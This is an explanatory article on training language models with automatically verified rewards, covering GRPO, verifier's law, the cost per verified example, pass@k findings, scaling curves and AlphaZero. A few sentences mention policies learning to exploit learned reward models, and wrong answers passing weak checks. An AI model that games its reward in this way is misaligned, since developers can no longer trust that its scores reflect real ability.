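# Cheap verification as the condition for turning compute into training data

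## How an automatic check turns computing power into training data

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of human writing (pre-training) and then on specific tasks such as answering questions or writing programs (post-training). For most of the technology's short history, people supplied the data for both stages, first web pages and books, and later sample answers and ratings. Post-training now also relies heavily on data generated by the model itself. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic procedure checks each attempt, and the checked attempts serve as training data. If the check is cheap and reliable, a developer can get more data by buying more computing power. Without such a check, more computing power produces only more text of unknown quality.

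The *policy* is the model being trained, and an *attempt* is one complete output it produces for one problem. A *verifier* is the procedure that scores the attempt. It can be the rules of a game, a proof checker, an answer key, a suite of program tests or another model. The *reward* is the number the verifier assigns, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

### The limited stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of usable public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (A token is a fragment of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word.) They expected, with 80% confidence, that models would use up that stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. The date is uncertain, and two years earlier the same group had expected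 high-quality text to run out by 2024. It moved the date once it became clear that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections such as books and papers, and that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm. It is clearer that computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and nothing suggests that the amount people write is growing nearly that fast.

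Models can generate text to make up for a shortage, but training on that text works badly if nothing filters it. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues trained models on generated data for two tasks, computing the eigenvalues of small matrices and summarizing news. The new models did worse than the model that had generated the data, and using more generated data did not fix this. Researchers call this decline model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse occurred when each generation's outputs replaced the original human data, but not when the outputs accumulated alongside it. Still, a developer short of text needs models to improve, not just avoid decline. Stanford HAI still finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training, although mixing the two can speed up training considerably.

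Feng and colleagues used a model trained on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. They had it generate 50 candidate answers for each new matrix and counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the truth. The candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was correct for 19.2% of the matrices. Choosing the best of the 50, as a perfect outside check would, raised this to 60.4%. The model could therefore often produce a correct answer, but its own probabilities often failed to identify it.

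Selection also changes what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with a small image generator trained on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own pictures. The digits degraded badly without a filter, but when an external verifier discarded the poor ones, they ended up looking comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. The verifier supplied information that the generator lacked, but its biases also limited the improvement. The paper's theory predicts that unless the verifier is perfectly reliable, the gains will level off and may reverse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) summarizes experiments in which training on a verified subset of synthetic data can work much better than training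 on the unfiltered whole, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written dataset.

### The training loop

An automatic check turns computing power into training data in four steps: pose a problem, sample the model's attempts, score them with the check, and train the model on the scores. The process then repeats with the slightly changed model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually complete account of one such run, for a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

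In each step of DeepSeek's training run, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions from mathematics, programming and logic. It chose each token partly at random, so the 16 attempts differed. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit later raised to 65,536. Fixed rules then scored the attempts. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with the stored answer. For a programming problem, the verifier ran the code against test cases. A second rule, with equal weight, rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning with the prescribed tags. The training algorithm then used all 512 scored attempts to adjust the model's parameters. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, and no person wrote or graded any of them.

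The rules scored only the final answer, because DeepSeek hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. The company also did not use learned reward models (models trained on human preferences to score outputs) for the reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies learn to exploit them during long training runs.

People still had to write the questions and work out the answers. More computing power produces more attempts at each problem, not more problems, and the supply of problems is limited to those the verifier can check. DeepSeek's collection for reinforcement learning held about 26,000 mathematics questions with a number, an expression or an equation as the answer, and 22,000 multiple-choice questions in the sciences. It excluded mathematical proofs, which are most of what mathematicians do, because their correctness is hard to determine.

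### From scores to training

The simplest way to use a score is to keep the attempts that pass and discard the rest, which is called *rejection sampling*. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration with language models. It started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and about ten worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a training set. The procedure discarded every attempt with a wrong answer, trained the original model to imitate the remaining attempts, and used the improved model to generate the next batch. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model reached 72.5% accuracy, which was 12.5 points above GPT-J trained to give answers directly and close to the 73.0% of a trained model thirty times as large.

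This method assumes that reasoning which ends in a right answer tends to be better reasoning. But poor reasoning can also pass the check, since a blind guess among five options is right one time in five. A more serious limitation was that questions the model never answered correctly added nothing to the training set, so progress stopped when the model ran out of new problems it could solve. Zelikman and colleagues worked around this by showing the model the right answer, asking for reasoning that led to it, and storing that reasoning without the hint.

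They also pointed out that their filter is a crude form of reinforcement learning, the family of methods in which a system learns from rewards instead of from examples to copy. The standard recipe changes the model's parameters in the direction

reward × ∇ log(probability of the attempt),

averaged over many attempts. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient: the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that the attempt becomes more probable. Set the reward to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the failed attempts drop out of the average. What remains is imitation of the passes.

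Failures carry information too, and a method that ignores them wastes it. The most common way of using both is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The idea is to compare each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If a group of G attempts earns rewards r₁ to r_G, then attempt i gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

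Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass gets the weight (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each fail gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the two passing attempts more probable and every token of the six failing ones less probable, in proportion to those weights. The eight weights sum to zero, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding. Rejection sampling would instead give each pass a weight of 1 and each fail a weight of 0.

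In general, if a share p of the group passes, each pass gets the weight √((1−p)/p) and each fail gets −√(p/(1−p)). A single success in eight gets +2.65 because it is rare. With seven successes in eight, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every weight is zero, so the group contributes nothing to training, however much computing power went into producing it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that such groups are common even when the verifier is correct, and that DAPO, a variant of the algorithm, filters them out. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation. The weights in the example would then be +0.75 and −0.25, and groups with lopsided results would count for less relative to evenly split ones.

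Two further terms in the algorithm keep the policy from changing too abruptly. One caps the benefit of changing an attempt's probability in a single update. The other penalizes the policy for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek updated every 400 steps in the R1-Zero run.

GRPO's main attraction is that it doesn't need the second network used by its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains this network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and judges each attempt against that prediction. GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average reward instead. Because an attempt's weight then depends entirely on the other attempts in its group, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per problem, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Removing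 the second network did not bring a clear gain in quality. In a comparison on mathematics problems in *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close to it after careful tuning.

GRPO also assigns credit coarsely. PPO's second network lets it weight each token separately, whereas GRPO with a single score per attempt applies one number to the whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. An irrelevant step in a passing attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Only averaging over a great many attempts can separate the two, which is another reason the check has to take little compute.

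### Origins

Training programs on their own automatically scored attempts is older than language models. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go purely by playing against itself, with the rules of the game as its verifier (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*, an openly published recipe for post-training. They took the usual procedure for training on human preferences and replaced the learned reward model with a function that returns 10 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. Their roughly 30,000 prompts were school and competition mathematics, plus instructions whose constraints a program could test. In their experiments, adding a reward model's scores to the verified reward made results worse.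 They trained with PPO, so RLVR does not require GRPO, which was itself first used with a learned reward model in *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek-R1 combined GRPO with rule-based rewards in January 2025 and made the combination popular. According to Gupta and Joshi, RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this experience into a general claim. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do: a sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to verify. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties:

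- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** many checks can run at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- **Continuous reward:** the check can rank solutions to one problem by how good they are.

GRPO's arithmetic shows why each of these properties should matter. Speed and scale determine how many groups of attempts a developer can check. Agreement and low noise determine whether the better attempts get the positive weights. A continuous reward helps on hard problems, where a pass/fail check gives all eight attempts a zero and so provides no signal, while a graded check could still distinguish a near miss from nonsense. Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack this last property, and suggests averaging pass/fail results over many examples instead.

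Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view by considering the task's environment. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted that November, Karpathy considers how far an AI can "practice" something and names three conditions. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt. Efficiency and rewardability overlap with Wei's list. Resettability is not on that list, but GRPO depends on it, because eight attempts can be compared fairly only if they all start from the same place.

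Wei's "law" is a conjecture. Wei claims that ease of training is proportional to verifiability, but gives no units for either and no rule for combining the five properties of verifiability. The law therefore can't be used to decide, for example, whether a task with a fast but noisy check is more verifiable than one with a slow, exact check. The supporting evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Benchmarks therefore include almost no hard-to-check tasks, and can't show that such tasks are harder to train on. A proper test would compare tasks of similar difficulty that differ in how well a machine can check them. The second half of the claim is also hard to refute, because anyone can say that a checkable task AI fails to solve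 was impossible. Given how the loop works, it is still plausible that tasks that are easier to check are easier to train on, but how strong this relationship is and whether it holds across the whole range of tasks are open questions.

Wei observes that people can make a problem easier to verify by doing some of the checking work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does the same for a program. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim distinguishes between problems that contain everything needed to check a solution and problems that can be checked only with stored information the solver doesn't have. Without the key, verifying the answer to a competition problem can be almost as hard as finding it. For the first kind of problem, a system can use computing power to search for a solution that nobody knows yet, as Google's AlphaEvolve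 does when it looks for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. When the check depends on an answer key, the policy trains on problems that someone has already solved, and the developer hopes that the skill extends to new ones.

At the other extreme are tasks whose answers take no time to propose but years to check. Wei's example is recommending a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli. Business strategy is even harder to check, because the market changes and a second attempt can't be made under the same conditions as the first. Seven kinds of task compare with the two lists roughly as follows.

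| Task | What decides success | Agreed standard | Fast, and many at once | Noise in the verdict | Graded score | Same start for every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules, at the end of the game | Yes | Yes | None | No: win, draw or loss | Yes |
| Proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics | The proof checker; no key needed | Yes, for the formal statement | Yes | Very low, if the formal statement matches the intended one | No: pass or fail | Yes |
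| Numerical answers | A stored answer | Yes | Yes | Low; unusual formats cause wrong rejections | No: pass or fail | Yes |
| Programs with unit tests | Tests that someone wrote beforehand | Mostly | Usually | Moderate; wrong programs can pass thin tests | Partly: share of tests passed | Yes |
| Essays | Readers, or a model acting as judge | No | Only with a model as judge | High | Yes, but readers disagree | Yes |
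| Diets | Health of many people over years | Largely | No | High | Yes | Only roughly, with new participants |
| Business strategy | The firm's later results | Partly | No | Very high; luck and rivals intervene | Yes: profit, for instance | No |

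## What a verified example costs

Whether a check counts as cheap depends on the price of the attempts it scores and on how often they succeed. Suppose an attempt costs *a*, a check costs *c*, and the policy gets a share *p* of its attempts at a problem right. This share is the *pass rate*. If the verifier never errs, the developer needs 1/p attempts on average to get one correct attempt, and pays for an attempt and a check each time:

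cost of one correct, accepted example = (a + c) / p.

If an attempt costs $0.02 and a check costs $0.001, a correct example costs $0.021/0.25 = $0.084 when one attempt in four passes, and $21 when one in a thousand does. If a specialist has to read each attempt for $50, a correct example costs $50.02/0.25, or about $200, when one in four passes. A million dollars then buys about 5,000 examples instead of 12 million. Cheaper computing power would hardly change that, because attempts make up less than a tenth of a percent of the cost. With the $0.001 check, attempts make up most of the cost, and halving the price of the check would save only about 2%. Once a check costs much less than an attempt, only cheaper attempts or a higher pass rate can substantially lower the cost of an example.

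Two cents is a realistic price for an attempt. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours. The run made 5.3 million attempts, so each took about 68 seconds of GPU time, including training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is just under four cents.

Automatic checks differ in how much computation they need. Comparing a number with a stored answer takes a few operations on a short string. Running a test suite takes as long as the submitted program takes to run, and a Lean check takes as long as the proof checker needs to work through the proof. A model judge needs the same kind of hardware as the policy and has to read the whole attempt. If it also writes out its reasoning, the check can take as much computation as the attempt, doubling the total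 for each example. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) therefore counts the computation spent on scoring as part of a fixed training budget.

### Problems that are too easy or too hard

The formula gives the price of a correct example but not its value for training. A policy that solves a problem 99 times in 100 supplies correct examples for about two cents each and has almost nothing left to learn from them. Information theory offers a rough measure. On average, a pass/fail verdict carries

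H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and a verdict reaches it only at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 the average is 0.08 bits, because 99 verdicts in 100 are the failure anyone would have predicted. The rare pass carries 6.6 bits, but the developer has to pay for a hundred attempts to see one.

Group-relative training has a sharper cutoff, since a group in which every attempt gets the same reward contributes nothing. For a group of G attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

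1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

For groups of eight, this is 99% at p = 0.5 and 8% at p = 0.01. At the same illustrative prices of $0.02 and $0.001, the quantities compare as follows.

| Pass rate | Cost of one correct example | Average bits per verdict | Groups of 8 with mixed results | Cost of one mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $21 | 0.01 | 0.8% | $21 |
| 0.01 | $2.10 | 0.08 | 8% | $2.17 |
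| 0.25 | $0.084 | 0.81 | 90% | $0.19 |
| 0.5 | $0.042 | 1 | 99% | $0.17 |
| 0.99 | $0.021 | 0.08 | 8% | $2.17 |

Very easy problems therefore supply the cheapest correct examples, but a useful group costs as much there as it does on very hard ones. (The hard end also needs a more accurate verifier, since even a few wrongly accepted attempts can outnumber the correct ones.)

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how fast a policy learns under GRPO in a simplified model with a single problem. With a perfect verifier, the pass rate p rises at a speed proportional to (p(1 − p))^{3/2}. Learning is fastest at p = 0.5, runs at about 65% of that speed at p = 0.25, and is more than a hundred times slower at p = 0.01. It stops at p = 0 and p = 1.

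As the policy improves, problems keep moving out of the useful range. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. The share of total training weight on problems with seven or eight successful attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they dropped groups of attempts that all had the same score from each batch, and when they permanently retired problems with a pass rate of 0.9 or more. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes a method that concentrates training on the kinds of problem where the policy has the most room to improve. This method had the highest average final performance of those compared on number puzzles, decimal arithmetic and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Any selection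 method still needs enough problems at the right difficulty.

Longer tasks provide less information per token. One verdict covers the whole attempt, so an attempt of 32,768 tokens, the initial limit in DeepSeek's run, yields at most 0.00003 bits per token. Pre-training, by contrast, provides a correct next token at every position. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as next-token prediction.

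Attempts at long tasks also succeed less often. The probability of success falls exponentially with the length of the chain of reasoning, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the "multiplicative barrier". If each step is right 95% of the time and costs $0.002, a ten-step attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and a correct example costs about 3.3 cents. A hundred-step attempt succeeds 0.6% of the time, so a correct example costs about $34, roughly a thousand times as much.

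If practice on short problems raises the reliability of each step from 95% to 99%, the hundred-step task succeeds 37% of the time and the price of a correct example falls to 55 cents. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* explains in the same way why new abilities appear during training. Practice on solvable problems improves the component skills until the model can solve problems that had been out of reach.

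### When no attempt succeeds

When p = 0, no budget is large enough, because rejection sampling and GRPO learn nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the starting model cannot generate any correct answers.

A pass rate of exactly zero is rare, however, because a language model that picks its tokens partly at random gives almost any text some probability, however tiny. In practice, successes must turn up often enough within the budget. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often is enough. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games in which a player must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The key usually opens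 the chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. They controlled how often a model would try the hammer by controlling how often the games showed a timely switch to it. They then trained the models with a form of GRPO, normally on 102,400 attempts per run.

Near the boundary, a run almost always learned to switch for all nine rules under test or for none of them. The best predictor of whether a run would learn was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, which can be calculated before training. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80. When the switch had appeared in at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the games, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it rarer because the key kept earning rewards. But with four or eight times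 the budget at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, close to the predicted 15.1.

The barrier is therefore largely financial. If a large model also needed 35 successful groups, establishing a behaviour with a pass rate of one in a thousand would cost about $740 at the prices above, and one with a pass rate of one in a million about $740,000. These estimates give only a sense of scale, because the figure of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters and changed with the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model. Group size also matters. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little.

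Training on other problems can improve a model's performance on a problem it has never solved. In one of the runs, the model never tried the hammer on one rule during training, but its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit elsewhere. Developers can also bring in outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model picks up. The method improved both first-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. But the teacher is an extra source of information, so the data no longer come from computing power and a check alone.

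### Whether training creates ability or sharpens it

If successes have to occur before training can reinforce them, RLVR might only make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The usual test is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at high k shows which problems a model can solve at all.

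Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. For example, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) might solve one problem in a two-problem benchmark on 30% of attempts and the other on 2%. Its pass@1 is then 16%, and its pass@256 is above 99%. If training raises the first problem's pass rate to 90% and lowers the second's to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

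Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared trained models from several families with their starting points, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt (k = 1), but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. When they trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

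A base model given hundreds of tries could get some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that the training had made existing lines of reasoning more frequent without adding new ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

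The main reply at the time was that such runs were too short. Liu and colleagues (2025) used their ProRL method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, the training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested that reply and many other training recipes by comparing 20 released models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. Yang gave each model eight attempts per problem under fixed token limits and divided the change in accuracy into three parts: finishing before the limit, being right once finished, and solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When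 models had enough tokens to finish, the gain came mostly from finished answers being right more often. Newly solvable problems, minus those the trained model could no longer solve, added at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. For the later ProRL model, the whole gain on physics at its own training limit came from finishing in time. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, so even the 2.1 points may include some luck. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up as newly solvable when Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions.

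Yang's figure is net, though, so it can hide gains that losses cancel out. When Chen and colleagues followed individual problems, they found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model could already solve. Even one success in eight attempts at a problem implies a pass@256 of nearly 100%, so more training on it cannot extend what the model can solve, but does narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Between the 5th and 20th pass over the data, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

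Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on harder benchmarks. The method gave every failed attempt a negative reward even when the whole group failed, which pushes the model away from its usual mistakes and leaves more probability for everything else. On the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem competition, a refined version raised the number of problems solved at pass@256 from 16 to 19, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 14. On three larger benchmarks, the refined version matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point, and its pass@1 was somewhat lower than GRPO's.

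The strongest evidence for new ability comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small model the individual rules of a symbol-rewriting puzzle, then gave it puzzles too long to solve one rule at a time within 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final symbol, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step. Qwen3-4B, a general language model, showed a similar result when trained to simplify logic circuits. At four difficulty levels where the starting model rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts.

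The same study also shows why failed attempts are worth keeping. Rejection sampling improved faster at first and then levelled off, because it copied everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that did no harm. GRPO could suppress those steps because they were more common among the failures. The combined steps appeared only when pre-training had already included chains of the simpler ones, so the study doesn't show ability arising from nothing.

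Results on ordinary benchmarks are mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models of 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most commonly, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a planning task the 14-billion-parameter model had rarely solved before training, its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. According to their theory, both outcomes are possible because pass@N depends mainly on problems with a pass rate near 1/N, and training can raise or lower those pass rates, depending on whether it favours the strategies the problems need. So even a rise in pass@1024 may come from strategies the base model already had but seldom used.

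The evidence suggests that, at the scales tested, RLVR usually sharpens what a model can already do, and that it produces new combinations of existing skills when the task requires them and the training reaches them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of their own training runs, reports a typical trade-off in which first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show what much larger models and longer runs can do. Sharpening is also valuable in itself, because raising a pass rate from 1% to 50% cuts the cost of a correct example from $2.10 to four cents, and because most users want a right answer at the first attempt.

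### How performance rises with training compute

The companies with the largest runs publish little about how much a developer gains by buying more attempts. Ord worked from charts that OpenAI released with its reasoning models. The chart for o1, the first of these models, plots accuracy on AIME problems against computing power on a logarithmic scale, once for reinforcement learning and once for *inference*, the computation a finished model uses to answer. A hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in training raised it from about 33% to 66%. Accuracy thus rose about half as steeply with training, so going from 20% to 80% would take the square of a hundredfold increase, or 10,000 times as much training. A later chart fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

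Developers could afford such increases because they started with very little reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training alone. A July 2025 chart from xAI suggested that the two stages cost the same for its Grok 4 model. At that point, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that an improvement comparable to a new GPT generation would need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, and predicted in November 2025 that cheap gains would end after another tenfold or hundredfold increase.

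The half-slope estimate is better supported than the forecast. It rests mostly on one kind of competition problem, but comparisons of successive OpenAI models on other benchmarks were consistent with it. The millionfold figure combines several rough conversions, from pre-training to inference and from inference to reinforcement learning, and an error in any exponent changes the result by a large factor. The forecast also assumes that the method remains about as efficient. Because a company pays for training once but for inference on every query, ten times the training can still be cheaper than three times the inference for the same gain if the company answers enough queries.

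Khatri and colleagues measured such curves directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the pass rate R on held-out mathematics problems to the formula

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the computing power spent, R₀ the starting pass rate and A the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computing power that delivers half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, a run gets 9% of the gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 91% at ten times C_mid. The next tenfold increase adds only 8 points. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the middle of this S-shaped curve looks like a straight line, which is how Ord also interprets the lines in OpenAI's charts.

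For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. In a comparison of training recipes, the best one had a fitted ceiling of 0.61. But the ceiling depends on the model, method and set of problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer attempts also raised it, and a larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the training compute. The experiments used additional compute to make more passes over the same roughly 53,000 problems, so the curves describe the effect of more attempts at a fixed set of problems.

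Newer measurements disagree about when the curve bends. Meta reported in April 2026 that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs and found the fits nearly indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, using almost twice the computing power, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming flattened as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the computing power for both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and found that the learning curve in reinforcement learning depends on how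 much pre-training came before. A developer who wants more from each checked attempt may therefore do better to spend part of the budget on a stronger starting model, which succeeds more often from the start.

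## Games and formal proofs: checks fixed by rules

For board games and formal proofs, the rules that the verifier applies also define success. A chess position is either checkmate or not, and a formal proof either follows the rules of its logic or breaks them. The verifier therefore needs no answer key and can't be wrong about what it tests. Problems are the scarce input. In a game, the policy can generate them by playing. In mathematics, a person or a program must write each problem in a language that a proof checker can read, and this translation accounts for much of the cost and most of the errors.

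### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. DeepMind described it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero started from a neural network with random parameters and used no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and a number v that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is.

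AlphaZero chooses each move with a tree search that simulates 800 continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that have led to good positions so far. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. For example, if the network gave a move a probability of 0.3 and 400 of the 800 simulations began with it, its π is 0.5. Because the search looks ahead, π is usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities, p. AlphaZero picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

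That single result labels every position in the game. If White wins, each position with White to move gets the target +1, and each position with Black to move gets −1. Every position also gets its own π as the target for the move probabilities. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result, the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. One result says little about any one position, since the winner may have blundered on move 20 and won anyway, but such accidents average out over millions of games. The search also provides a separate, more detailed target at every move. A better network then makes the next search better, and the search in turn supplies better targets.

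DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. It used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's AI chips, to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the networks.

| Game | Training time | Games played | Time per move in training | Overtook an earlier champion program after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 40 ms | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 80 ms | less than 2 hours (Elmo) |
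| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 200 ms | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

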